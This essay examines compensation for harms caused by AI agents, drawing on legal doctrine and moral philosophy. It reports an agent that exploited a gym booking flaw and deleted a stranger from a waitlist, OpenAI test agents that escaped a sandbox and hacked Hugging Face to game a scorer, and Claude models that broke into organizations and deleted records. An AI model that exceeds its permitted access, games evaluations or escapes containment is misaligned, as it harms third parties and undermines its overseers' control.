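# Should AI agents compensate the people they harm, and does compensation license harm?

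## What counts as harm by an AI agent, and what counts as compensation?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying things, sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Agents now work on booking systems, bank accounts and company networks that belong to other people, and some have harmed people who never agreed to deal with them. This raises the questions of what those people are owed and whether being ready to pay makes it acceptable to harm them.

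A small Australian case, made public in August 2026, involves nearly all the parties that can be involved when an AI agent causes harm. Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* reports that Andrew Bird, head of AI at the technology company Affinda, had been experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, running on Anthropic's Claude model. He wanted a place in one of his gym's oversubscribed morning classes, and the agent found a flaw in the booking software that opened up classes far beyond the normal booking window. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, reported that the agent discovered it could cancel other customers' reservations and removed the first person on the list, which moved Bird to third. When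 Bird told it to undo the change, it replied that it could not put the person back.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the agent "allegedly" bumped the stranger from the class. But the agent's message to Bird, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, mentions "the person in waitlist position #1", so the stranger probably lost a place on the waitlist, not in the class. Several of these accounts draw on one investigation by the broadcaster ABC and should count as one source. The stakes were tiny compared with those of the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discussed alongside the gym case, but a small case is easier to analyze.

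Bird was the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acted. He was also its operator, the person or company that puts an agent to use, because he ran OpenClaw himself. With a commercial product, the operator would more often be a company. Anthropic was the model's developer, and OpenClaw's programmers wrote the software around the model. The stranger was a third party, meaning anyone an agent affects other than its principal, operator or developer. The gym was also a third party, although its booking system didn't check who was cancelling whose reservation, and whoever wrote that software contributed to what happened.

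Bird may well owe the stranger money for the lost place, but paying it would not show that he could rightly have told the agent, a day earlier, to remove the stranger and send the money. A duty to pay also doesn't always mean that someone acted wrongly. A paramedic who scrapes a parked car on the way to a patient may have done the right thing and still owe the owner for the paint. So people can agree that an agent's victims should be compensated and still disagree about whether an agent may harm people if it plans to compensate them.

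### Harm

A person suffers harm when something leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Here, that means comparing what happened to the stranger with what would have happened if the agent had left the list alone, rather than with the stranger's situation beforehand. If a burst pipe had closed the gym that morning, the stranger would have missed the class anyway, so the agent would not have harmed them.

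The stranger lost a chance of getting into the class. Suppose, using invented figures, that four people were on the list with Bird last, and that first place carried a 70 per cent chance of getting in and fourth place a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that the stranger noticed the removal and rejoined at the bottom.

| Person | Chance before | Chance after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
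| The stranger (first, then fourth) | 70% | 20% | −50 |
| Second in line | 45% | 70% | +25 |
| Third in line | 30% | 45% | +15 |
| Bird (fourth, then third) | 20% | 30% | +10 |

If the class is worth $20 to the stranger, the removal cost them half of that, $10. Bird gained only a fifth of the chance that the stranger lost. The rest went to two people who hadn't asked for it and may never have known about it.

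Once the class is over, the stranger has lost either $20 or nothing. If one, two or three places came free, they missed a class they would have attended and lost $20. If none came free, or four did, they lost nothing. The average loss is still $10, but no victim loses that amount, so anyone who sets compensation has to choose between paying for the lost chance and paying for the actual loss.

Harm in this sense does not require wrongdoing. If Bird had taken the last spot himself the moment it opened, someone slower would have been worse off but would have had no grounds for complaint. Wrongdoing can also occur without harm. Even if no place came free, the agent wronged the stranger by removing them from a list they had every right to be on.

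The advance bookings raise a different difficulty, because any class that Bird could hold beyond the normal window was one that some other member might have had, and nobody can say which member. Ordinary compensation handles this loss badly, since there is no particular person to pay. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classifies the unfair access as harm to a community and the episode as an AI incident. That classification carries little authority, since an AI system wrote it and it does not represent the OECD's official view.

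Courts make much the same comparison between actual and alternative events. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, sets out how existing English law deals with unintended AI harms. The statement, published in July 2026, does not bind judges but may persuade them. According to Slaughter and May's summary, *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a person is usually liable only for loss that would not have arisen "but for" what they did or failed to do.

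That test gives odd results when many causes combine. Suppose a hundred agents send so many requests to a booking site that it crashes, and no one agent's requests were necessary or sufficient for the crash. Each operator could truthfully say that the site would have crashed without its agent. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes an exception in English law for some cases like this. Where several parties each breached a duty of care and together produced a single harm, it may be enough that one party's conduct "materially contributed to the damage". The Taskforce saw no reason in principle why that approach should not apply to AI.

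### Full compensation and the agreed price

Compensation is a payment or benefit meant to bring the harmed person back to the position they would have been in without the harm. It is full when it succeeds. Write *u* for how well off the stranger is, *w* for the stranger's money and *c* for the payment. Then *c* is full compensation when

*u*(place lost, *w* + *c*) = *u*(place kept, *w*).

In the example, *c* is $10. Once the stranger receives it, they should have no reason to prefer that the agent had left the list alone.

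Full compensation matches the lowest price the victim would have accepted, and a victim who can say no will usually get more than that. Suppose Bird had written to the stranger and offered to buy a swap of places. The class is worth $60 to Bird, so raising his chance from 20 to 70 per cent is worth $30. The stranger would accept no less than $10 and Bird would pay no more than $30, so they might settle at $20. If the agent forces the swap and Bird then pays full compensation, the stranger gets $10 and Bird keeps the whole $20 of benefit that the swap created.

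The two sums can also differ for other reasons. Some people would not sell at all, or not to this buyer, so there is no agreed price, though a court can still put a figure on the loss. Having something taken without consent may also hurt in itself. Someone who would gladly have sold their property for $10 might need $15 to feel as well off after a stranger's software deleted it without asking, and the full sum under the definition above is then $15. Lawyers distinguish between protecting something with a property rule, which requires the holder's consent, and with a liability rule, which requires only the payment of damages set by a third party.

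The agent did something worse than a forced swap. It moved Bird up by ten percentage points, which was worth $6 to him but cost the stranger $10. No price would have suited both of them, and the stranger would have refused if asked for consent.

### What else the stranger could ask for

Restitution here means making amends to the harmed person by returning, repairing or paying. In this case, its simplest form would be giving back the first place on the list. Bird tried to arrange this, but the agent could not do it, though the gym's staff perhaps could have. Returning the place avoids guessing at chances and dollar values, but it is only possible before the class. Afterward, the only remedies left are money or a place in another class.

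Legal writers also use "restitution" for making a wrongdoer give up the gain from a wrong, whatever the victim lost. A clearer name for this is disgorgement. Bird would go back to fourth place or hand over $6, which would not cover the stranger's $10 loss because most of the benefit went to the two people in between. Often the wrongdoer gains more than the victim loses. An agent that copies a rival's customer list may earn its principal far more than the rival loses, so compensation alone would leave the principal with a profit.

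Punishment depends on how serious the wrong was and need not match anyone's loss. The gym might suspend Bird's membership, or a court might fine him if it found that he had committed an offence, but the stranger would receive none of the money. An injunction is a court order to stop doing something or to change how it is done, and is meant to prevent future harm. A judge could forbid Bird to run the agent on the booking system, which would protect the stranger's place next week but would not make up for the one already lost.

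An apology doesn't restore a lost place or pay for a class, but it can acknowledge that somebody had a claim and that someone else ignored it. The agent's "sorry about that", which Tom's Hardware quoted in its headline, was written to Bird, who had lost nothing. To count as an apology to the stranger, it would at least have had to reach them.

### Rules of liability

Whether the stranger can demand payment from anyone in particular depends on which rule applies. Under negligence, a person is liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The stranger would have to show, for instance, that a careful user would have told the agent to leave other people's bookings alone. Under strict liability, a person is liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, so the stranger would need to prove only what Bird's agent did and what loss resulted. Vicarious liability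 makes one party answer for a wrong that another committed while acting for it. If a human assistant had deleted the reservation in the course of the job, the stranger could have claimed against the assistant's employer. A no-fault scheme pays injured people without proof that anyone was to blame. The stranger would submit evidence of the deletion and be paid from a common fund.

In the Taskforce's view, English law does not allow vicarious liability for AI agents, although the doctrine seems well suited to them. Mishcon de Reya explain that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a legal person. An employer may still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Some relationships also create duties that cannot be delegated. A hospital, for example, owes its patients safe treatment even when it hands the work to someone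 or something else, so it would probably be liable for harm by an AI even if it had not been negligent in using one. Bird owed the stranger no such duty.

Strict liability is also limited. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's conclusion that the English regime for defective products typically covers AI only inside a tangible product, which leaves out most standalone software. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that judges might adapt an older strict rule, about dangerous things "likely to do mischief" if they escape, to AI agents. That rule would fit an agent that breaks out of a test environment better than it fits Bird's agent, which was working on the site he had sent it to. In the United States, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful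 are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law.

That leaves negligence as the usual route, and the Taskforce thought careless users would likely be liable for harm they could have foreseen. In 2024, a reasonable person perhaps would not have foreseen that an agent asked about moving up a waiting list might delete someone from it. After the publicity of August 2026, a user would find it harder to claim surprise. An Australian court would apply its own law to Bird, but it would have to ask a similar question about what was foreseeable.

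### Where the money comes from

None of these rules takes money from the agent, because an agent normally has none. It may be able to use a payment card, but the card draws on someone else's account. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) cites a proposal to make AI programs legal persons with their own assets to pay damages from. He also quotes Matthew Oliver's objection that a program which cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

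For now, any payment has to come from the principal, the operator, the developer, an insurer or a fund. An insurer pays because one of the others bought a policy, and it recovers the cost through premiums. A fund pays out of money collected in advance from an industry or from taxpayers, which spreads the cost over many contributors who had nothing to do with the particular harm. The stranger receives the same $10 whoever pays. The choice of payer matters more to everyone else, because it determines who has a financial reason to stop the next agent from causing the same harm.

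Kolt calls the difficulty of choosing among so many contributors the "many hands problem". He argues that blame is a weak guide because each contributor can point to the agent's autonomy as an excuse. He suggests looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the gym case, those tests do not pick out one party. Bird could have given narrower instructions and can surely afford $10. Anthropic could train its models to leave strangers' reservations alone, and could easily pay for the lost class. OpenClaw's programmers could have required the user's approval before any cancellation, but an open-source project may have no money to pay compensation. The makers of the booking software could have prevented the removal with a single check on who was requesting it.

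## What have people harmed by AI agents asked for?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive, a non-profit law group and the state of California then each asked OpenAI for different things, and money could meet only some of their demands.

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running them with reduced safeguards in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks got online and entered Hugging Face, looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Accounts of the incident put the number of agents at about 700 or about 1,200. Both figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers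 from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations. Roughly 1,200 agents used a message board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has called METR's figure accurate, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) explains that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database, among other things. Hugging Face found no unauthorized software changes that had reached users. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could put a price on much of its own loss, such as staff time and the work of replacing credentials. The owner of the evaluation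 data is in a worse position, because test questions lose much of their value once the models being tested may have seen them, and deleting the public copy does not remove any copies that others have made.

### Computing power instead of damages

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, demanded that OpenAI release the agents' traces, meaning the full record of what they had done, and commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. He did not sue. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

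The computing power would not be compensation in the ordinary sense. If the break-in cost Hugging Face $2 million (an invented figure), full compensation would be that amount, paid to Hugging Face. The other $98 million would help prevent future attacks, and most of the people it helped would never have encountered one of OpenAI's agents. Delangue seems to have intended this. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) says he treated the attack as a problem for the whole field rather than one company's failure.

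Some security researchers disagree and blame human error in setting up the test environment. If they are right, there is less reason for a large industry-wide response and more reason for ordinary damages, since negligence law is meant to address carelessness by an identifiable company.

Delangue also had a practical reason to care about defensive tools. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, commercial AI services blocked the code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The company instead ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own systems. Cash could have met this need about as well as computing power, because Hugging Face could have used it to rent computers. It could also have used cash, but not computing power, to pay lawyers or reimburse customers.

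OpenAI's August account of its response describes new safeguards, monitoring and training methods. Its November reply to California, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), lists published reports, notices to affected organizations, stronger safeguards and a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Neither mentions payment or computing power for Hugging Face, though this doesn't rule out a private settlement, which the two companies might have reasons to keep quiet.

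### The agents' records

Money could not replace the agents' traces. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its own side, according to Dubach, but only OpenAI had the instructions the agents received and the reasoning they wrote down. A victim needs that material to judge whether the same thing is likely to happen again and to prove negligence.

OpenAI did give some of it to investigators, but not to the public. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as a 37-page technical report by OpenAI. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could cover and could redact anything not already public. It also limited the published analysis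 to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had used more than a hundred. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's plans for putting things right.

METR praised OpenAI's openness, and the access seems to have been generous by industry standards. But the investigators admitted that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting decisions. Investigators who depend on an invitation will always have that worry, while a court or regulator that can compel disclosure has less reason for it.

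State officials have tried to compel OpenAI to preserve and disclose information. In early August, fifteen attorneys general told the company to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena later that month in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California has since alleged that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

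Publishing all the traces, as Delangue wanted, could hurt other victims because the traces may contain working attack methods and data belonging to Hugging Face's customers. Anthropic faced this problem when it disclosed break-ins by its own Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the affected organizations. Giving each victim the records that concern it, and investigators the full set, would avoid most of this harm, but the research community would not get the full traces Delangue asked for.

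### A court order to stop

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST asked for an injunction but no damages, and that Hugging Face is not a party. LASST bases its right to sue on having had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, but it has not asked OpenAI to compensate it for that loss.

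The proposed order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorization (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST argues that California law already forbids this. If so, the order would mainly let a judge punish OpenAI for disobeying it.

An order against knowing access might not cover the kind of accident that led to the lawsuit. OpenAI says it linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. LASST addresses this by alleging both that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind.

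There is some evidence for both. METR found agents that recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. OpenAI concedes that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but says the leaders of its later security response did not understand the significance. A California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, but it does not obviously make a program's written reasoning count as the company's knowledge. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

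LASST asked for an injunction, so OpenAI would not meet its request by paying every past victim in full. An injunction would protect the people whose systems the agents might break into next. Nobody can identify those people yet, so nobody can pay them or ask for their consent.

Both companies also stopped some work voluntarily. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes pausing outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resuming them under new rules. Testers should now cut off internet access by default, tell the model which systems it may touch and monitor each run as it happens. These pauses probably did more for potential victims than a payment to Hugging Face would have. But each company decided for itself when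 it was safe to restart, and an injunction would give a judge some of that power.

### Profits and penalties

California's lawsuit of 16 November asks for much more. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Smalley adds that the state wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organizations lost, and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the judge counts cleanup costs as "money lost", Hugging Face could be compensated through a case it did not bring.

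The demand for profits is hard to apply because OpenAI probably gained nothing from the break-in that it could give up. The agents were trying to get around a check they believed the scorer would make. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, and the company reports that the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores.

California has a broader gain in mind. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety, and argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. Suppose proper safeguards would have cost OpenAI $30 million and delayed a product by a month, losing it another $50 million in profit. Skipping them would then have gained the company $80 million. If Hugging Face lost $2 million, full compensation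 would leave OpenAI $78 million ahead, and only disgorgement would take the rest. In a real case, the state would have to show what OpenAI would have earned had it been more careful, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence for that.

The size of the penalties depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. At $2,500 each, 80 violations would come to $200,000. If each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face counted as a violation instead, the total would be $1.75 million, which is still small for a company that Delangue thought could spare $100 million of computing power. But California also accuses OpenAI of misleading its users, and if each misled user counted as a violation, a million of them would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

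OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The objection doesn't reduce what OpenAI may owe Hugging Face, whose loss is the same however many other labs have the problem. It works better against the injunction, because an order that binds only OpenAI would leave its competitors free to continue similar tests.

### Victims who had not noticed

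The organizations that Anthropic's models broke into made no public demands. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July and managed to reach two of the organizations. Neither had noticed anything, so they could not have made demands before then. Anthropic began helping them to put things right. It also alerted the operators of PyPI, a public repository of Python software, where one model had posted a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems.

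In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. By then it had notified everyone affected, but the January victim had gone more than six months without hearing from the company whose model was responsible. No liability rule helps someone in that position, so a duty to look for victims and tell them has to come before any duty to pay.

A victim also has to know whom to ask. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it five days before OpenAI publicly admitted that the agents were its own. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California could sue because the agents had an owner. An agent that had copied itself to a rented server and paid its own bills would leave no obvious defendant, though Lopez concedes that nobody has documented such an agent yet.

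In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matched what their developer intended. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their targets were real. A victim that settled in July would have relied on too reassuring an account of what had happened.

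In its July account, Anthropic offers help with repairs but doesn't mention payment. How useful that help is depends on what the model did. In the most serious case, the model took credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company, and Anthropic later disclosed that the model had also deleted records. The company can change its credentials, and it can restore the records if it kept a backup. If it didn't, Anthropic could pay to have them reconstructed. The copied rows included data about the company's users, who may have a claim of their own. They would probably have to learn of the break-in from the company, which learned of it only from Anthropic.

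## Does paying for a harm make it permissible to cause it?

Most moral philosophers accept that someone who justifiably causes harm can still owe compensation, but few think that paying it is what justifies the harm. For example, a paramedic who scrapes a parked car may owe the owner for the paint. If the payment made the scrape acceptable, anyone willing to pay could scrape the car. Philosophers' reasons for rejecting this view are surprisingly hard to state.

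### Debts after justified harm

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who runs into a sudden blizzard in the mountains and will die without shelter. The hiker finds a locked, unoccupied cabin, breaks a window and waits out the storm inside, eating the owner's food and burning the owner's furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone thinks the hiker may do this but should pay for the damage afterward.

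Minnesota's supreme court reached a similar result in 1910, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* A steamship had just finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court accepted that the crew had acted as good sailors should, but it still made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had deliberately protected the ship in a way that damaged the dock. The court added that the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had driven a disabled ship into the dock. Two judges dissented, arguing that someone who rents out a dock accepts the risk of storms.

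The dock's owner probably had no right to untie the ship to protect the dock. Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam*, Vermont's supreme court had let a family sue a dock owner whose employee untied their boat during a storm. An owner can therefore lose the right to refuse the use of a dock in an emergency and still have a claim to payment.

The usual terms for such cases come from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You infringe a person's right when you do something they have a claim against your doing, and you violate it when doing so is also wrong. A burglar who breaks the cabin window violates the owner's right, while the hiker only infringes it. On this view, the hiker's debt is evidence that the owner had a right all along and that something weightier overrode it.

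Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, contrasts this with specificationism, the view that rights contain unstated exceptions. On this view, the cabin's owner has a right that people stay out unless their lives depend on coming in, so the hiker infringes no right. This explains why the hiker may enter, but it makes the debt puzzling, because people don't normally owe money for doing what nobody had a right to stop. A specificationist could reply that the owner's right contains a further clause, that people may enter in an emergency only if they pay. That fits the case, but it seems to describe the debt without explaining it.

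Spafford thinks both sides have been too quick to assume that infringing a right always creates a special duty to compensate. His main examples involve people who infringe a right by honest mistake. In one, a computer glitch sends out an email giving permission for something that the account's owner never agreed to. To fill in the details, suppose that the email appears to come from Ben, that it asks his neighbour Ann to cut down his apple tree, and that Ann does so. The tree was worth $1,000. Three plausible claims now conflict:

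1. Ann infringed Ben's right, since he never agreed to lose the tree.
2. Anyone who infringes a right must compensate the victim, and nobody else has the same duty.
3. It is unacceptably unfair to make Ann bear the whole cost, since she had every reason to think she was doing what Ben wanted.

Ben did nothing to give up his right, so it doesn't help to say he lost it. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen would instead make Ann pay. Somebody has to bear the cost, and leaving it with Ben, who made no choice, would be even less fair. Jorgensen adds that some people are more likely than others to have their wishes misread, and they would bear the cost again and again if victims had to pay for every honest mistake.

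Spafford replies that Ann and Ben could split the cost. He relies on luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others unless this reflects choices for which they are answerable. Someone who wrestles a coyote for fun and gets bitten has no claim on the neighbours, but someone bitten by a coyote from the zoo while running in a safe city does, because nobody could have foreseen it. Ann is like the runner, so if she and Ben are equally well off and nobody else is around to help, each should bear $500. In a community of a thousand people, each should bear a dollar. Even when others share the cost, only Ann owes Ben an apology.

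This will not persuade people who reject luck egalitarianism, and even those who accept it might distinguish the runner, who damaged nobody's property, from Ann, who cut down somebody's tree. Still, it is hard to explain why only the person who infringed the right should pay. The legal philosopher John Gardner, who saw liability as corrective justice, or the repair of wrongs by those who commit them, argued that the reason for a duty survives its breach. A bus passenger who forgets to pay the fare should mail a cheque later, because the company still needs the money to keep running. But Spafford points out that every other passenger also wants the buses to keep running, so this reason doesn't explain why the forgetful passenger in particular should pay.

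Unlike Ann, the hiker and the ship's crew knew what they were doing, and they did it to save themselves or their employer from a loss. Bazargan-Forward (2026), in *Compensation and Necessity in War*, argues that people who protect themselves this way shift their own misfortune onto someone else, and that compensation makes this less unfair. He also considers the luck egalitarian's answer, that society as a whole should pay. If a city of 100,000 people had split the $500 of damage to the dock, each person would have paid half a cent. But no such arrangement existed in Duluth, and when society can't be made to contribute, even a luck egalitarian should want the person who shifted the harm to pay half, which would be $250 for the ship's owner. The disagreement about justified and deliberate harm is then mostly about how much of the compensation the person who caused it should pay.

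### Why forbid anything, if the victim gets paid?

If full compensation really puts the victim back where they were, it isn't obvious why an emergency should be necessary. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a state that does little more than protect people's rights, has a section titled "Why ever prohibit?" The argument that worried him runs roughly as follows:

1. Full compensation leaves victims no worse off, by their own standards, than if nothing had happened to them.
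2. There is no good reason to forbid an act that leaves nobody worse off.
3. Some people would gain so much from infringing a right that they could pay full compensation and still come out ahead.
4. So they should be free to infringe the right, as long as they pay.

If this argument is sound, every right is protected by what lawyers call a liability rule, and nobody can refuse anything to a person with enough money.

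According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick saw rights as "side constraints", or limits on what anyone may do to a person however much good would come of it. His reason was that people live separate lives. It can make sense for one person to accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, but when one person suffers so that another can benefit, nobody gets both the pain and the benefit. That is a good objection to sacrificing some people for others, but less clearly an objection to infringing someone's right and then paying that same person in full, since on balance the person has sacrificed nothing.

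Nozick therefore needed other answers, and one of them was fear. People would dread having an arm broken even if they knew the attacker would pay for everything. Suppose attackers break ten people's arms a year in a town of a thousand, and each attacker pays in full, including for the victim's fear. The other 990 people are also afraid all year, and nobody pays them. It would be hard to charge any one attacker for their fear, because the town would have been nearly as frightened without that attack. So the attacks leave people worse off even though every victim receives full compensation.

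This answer works only for things that people fear, and few people fear that a stranger will borrow their lawnmower and leave generous payment. Nozick had a different objection to such cases. Someone who takes a thing and pays only full compensation keeps all the benefit of the exchange, as in the forced swap on the gym's waiting list, but would usually have to share that benefit if they had to ask first.

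A court could try to correct this by ordering the taker to pay the price the two people would have agreed on, but the best way to find that price is to let them negotiate. So when asking is practical, there is a good case for requiring people to ask first.

Money also can't make up for some injuries, such as death, and people who set out to cause a smaller injury can't be sure that it will stay small or that they will be able to afford the compensation. All these answers reflect a worry about what a system that permits harm in exchange for compensation does to people. Nozick wrote that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means", and that knowing this would itself burden the people living under it.

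Nozick also opposed banning everything that crosses another person's rights without consent, though these answers might seem to support such a ban. He thought it would make ordinary life impossible. Every driver puts pedestrians at some small risk and cannot find them all beforehand to ask permission. Even careful people cause accidents, and they would live in fear if every accident led to punishment. It is better to allow some risky activities and require payment when they go wrong. He admitted that he had no precise principle for deciding which activities to allow.

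When society does forbid a risky activity, Nozick thought that the people made safer by the ban should sometimes compensate those it puts at a disadvantage. His example was a person with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive. Most drivers with epilepsy might never hurt anyone, and losing the use of a car can make it hard to earn a living.

In a 2012 article in *Ethics*, David Sobel was more sympathetic to letting people cross a boundary and compensate. If people own themselves and their property as strictly as some libertarians believe, a wisp of smoke that drifts onto a neighbour's skin infringes the neighbour's rights. Banning every such infringement would leave people almost nothing they could safely do. Letting them infringe and pay compensation avoids this, and it doesn't obviously sacrifice anyone, because the neighbour ends up no worse off.

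A natural reply on Nozick's behalf is that ownership includes the right to decide how property is used. Someone who wants to leave their meadow empty loses something important if strangers may hold events there whenever they pay a fair rent, even if the owner becomes rich. The loss is worse when people take the owner's time as well as their land, because someone whose plans can always be interrupted for a fee doesn't really control their own life. Anyone who kept interrupting a scientist's work would also have to compensate for the discoveries and promotions the scientist might have had, which nobody could estimate with any confidence.

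This seems right about meadows and scientists, where the owner, the employer or the scientist can be asked for permission. It is much less convincing about smoke, because a factory can't ask everyone downwind. It also isn't using them as a means, since it would gain just as much if they lived elsewhere. Sobel's proposal looks best where asking is impossible and the harm is small, and in those cases it is close to what Nozick allowed.

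### When failing to pay makes the harm wrong

Payment may be necessary to justify a harm, even if it isn't sufficient. Bazargan-Forward argues for this with a case of self-defence. An attacker is about to shoot a woman, and she can save herself only by throwing a bomb, which will kill the attacker and break an innocent bystander's arm. Throwing the bomb is permissible because a broken arm is much less bad than a death. The attacker should pay for the arm, but he is dead, so she owes the compensation instead.

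Self-defence must be necessary, which means that the defender may not choose a more harmful option when a less harmful one would work about as well. The woman can throw the bomb and then pay, or throw it and refuse to pay. Both options save her life, but refusing leaves the bystander worse off. Paying costs her something, but that cost counts for less because she owes the money. Throwing the bomb and refusing to pay is therefore wrong, because it is unnecessarily harmful.

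On this view, there may be no fact about whether the woman acted permissibly until she pays or refuses. Bazargan-Forward thinks this is less strange than it sounds. When someone eats at a restaurant and leaves without paying, the wrong lies in the combination, not in either act alone. Similarly, the woman has a duty either to pay or not to throw the bomb.

One could object that this lumps together two separate acts. If a man exercises and then drives home drunk, the drunk driving doesn't make the exercise wrong. Perhaps the woman was right to throw the bomb and wrong to refuse payment later. Bazargan-Forward replies that this verdict is arbitrary, because someone could just as well take her refusal to pay as given and conclude that she shouldn't have thrown the bomb, since refusing to pay a person she had never hurt wouldn't have been wrong.

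That reply is more convincing for some refusals than for others. Suppose the woman throws the bomb intending to pay, then becomes greedy a year later. It's hard to believe that her later greed affects whether she was permitted to throw it, since she had no better option at the time. But if she has already decided not to pay when she throws it, she chooses the worse of two plans. Bazargan-Forward concludes that if she has made it clear she won't pay, and nobody could force her to afterward, others may sometimes use proportionate force to stop her from throwing the bomb. He applies the same reasoning to countries that fight in self-defence with no credible plan to compensate the civilians they injure.

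An earlier essay, *Compensation & Proportionality in War* (Bazargan-Forward, 2017), gives payment an even larger role. Suppose the only way to save two people from broken arms would break a third person's arm as a side effect. Most people would say the improvement is too small to justify hurting someone who was in no danger. But if there were a plan to pay the third person $200,000, the money would offset some of the suffering, and the total harm might then be small enough to justify the act.

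Bazargan-Forward compares two groups of a dozen people. In each group, everyone will lose an arm unless a bystander diverts a runaway trolley, which will then sever one stranger's arm. The first group is too poor to compensate the stranger, while the second could easily do so but doesn't want to. He thinks diverting the trolley is harder to justify for the second group, even though the stranger suffers the same injury and receives nothing either way. This has the awkward result that a dozen people could lose their arms because they are unwilling to pay.

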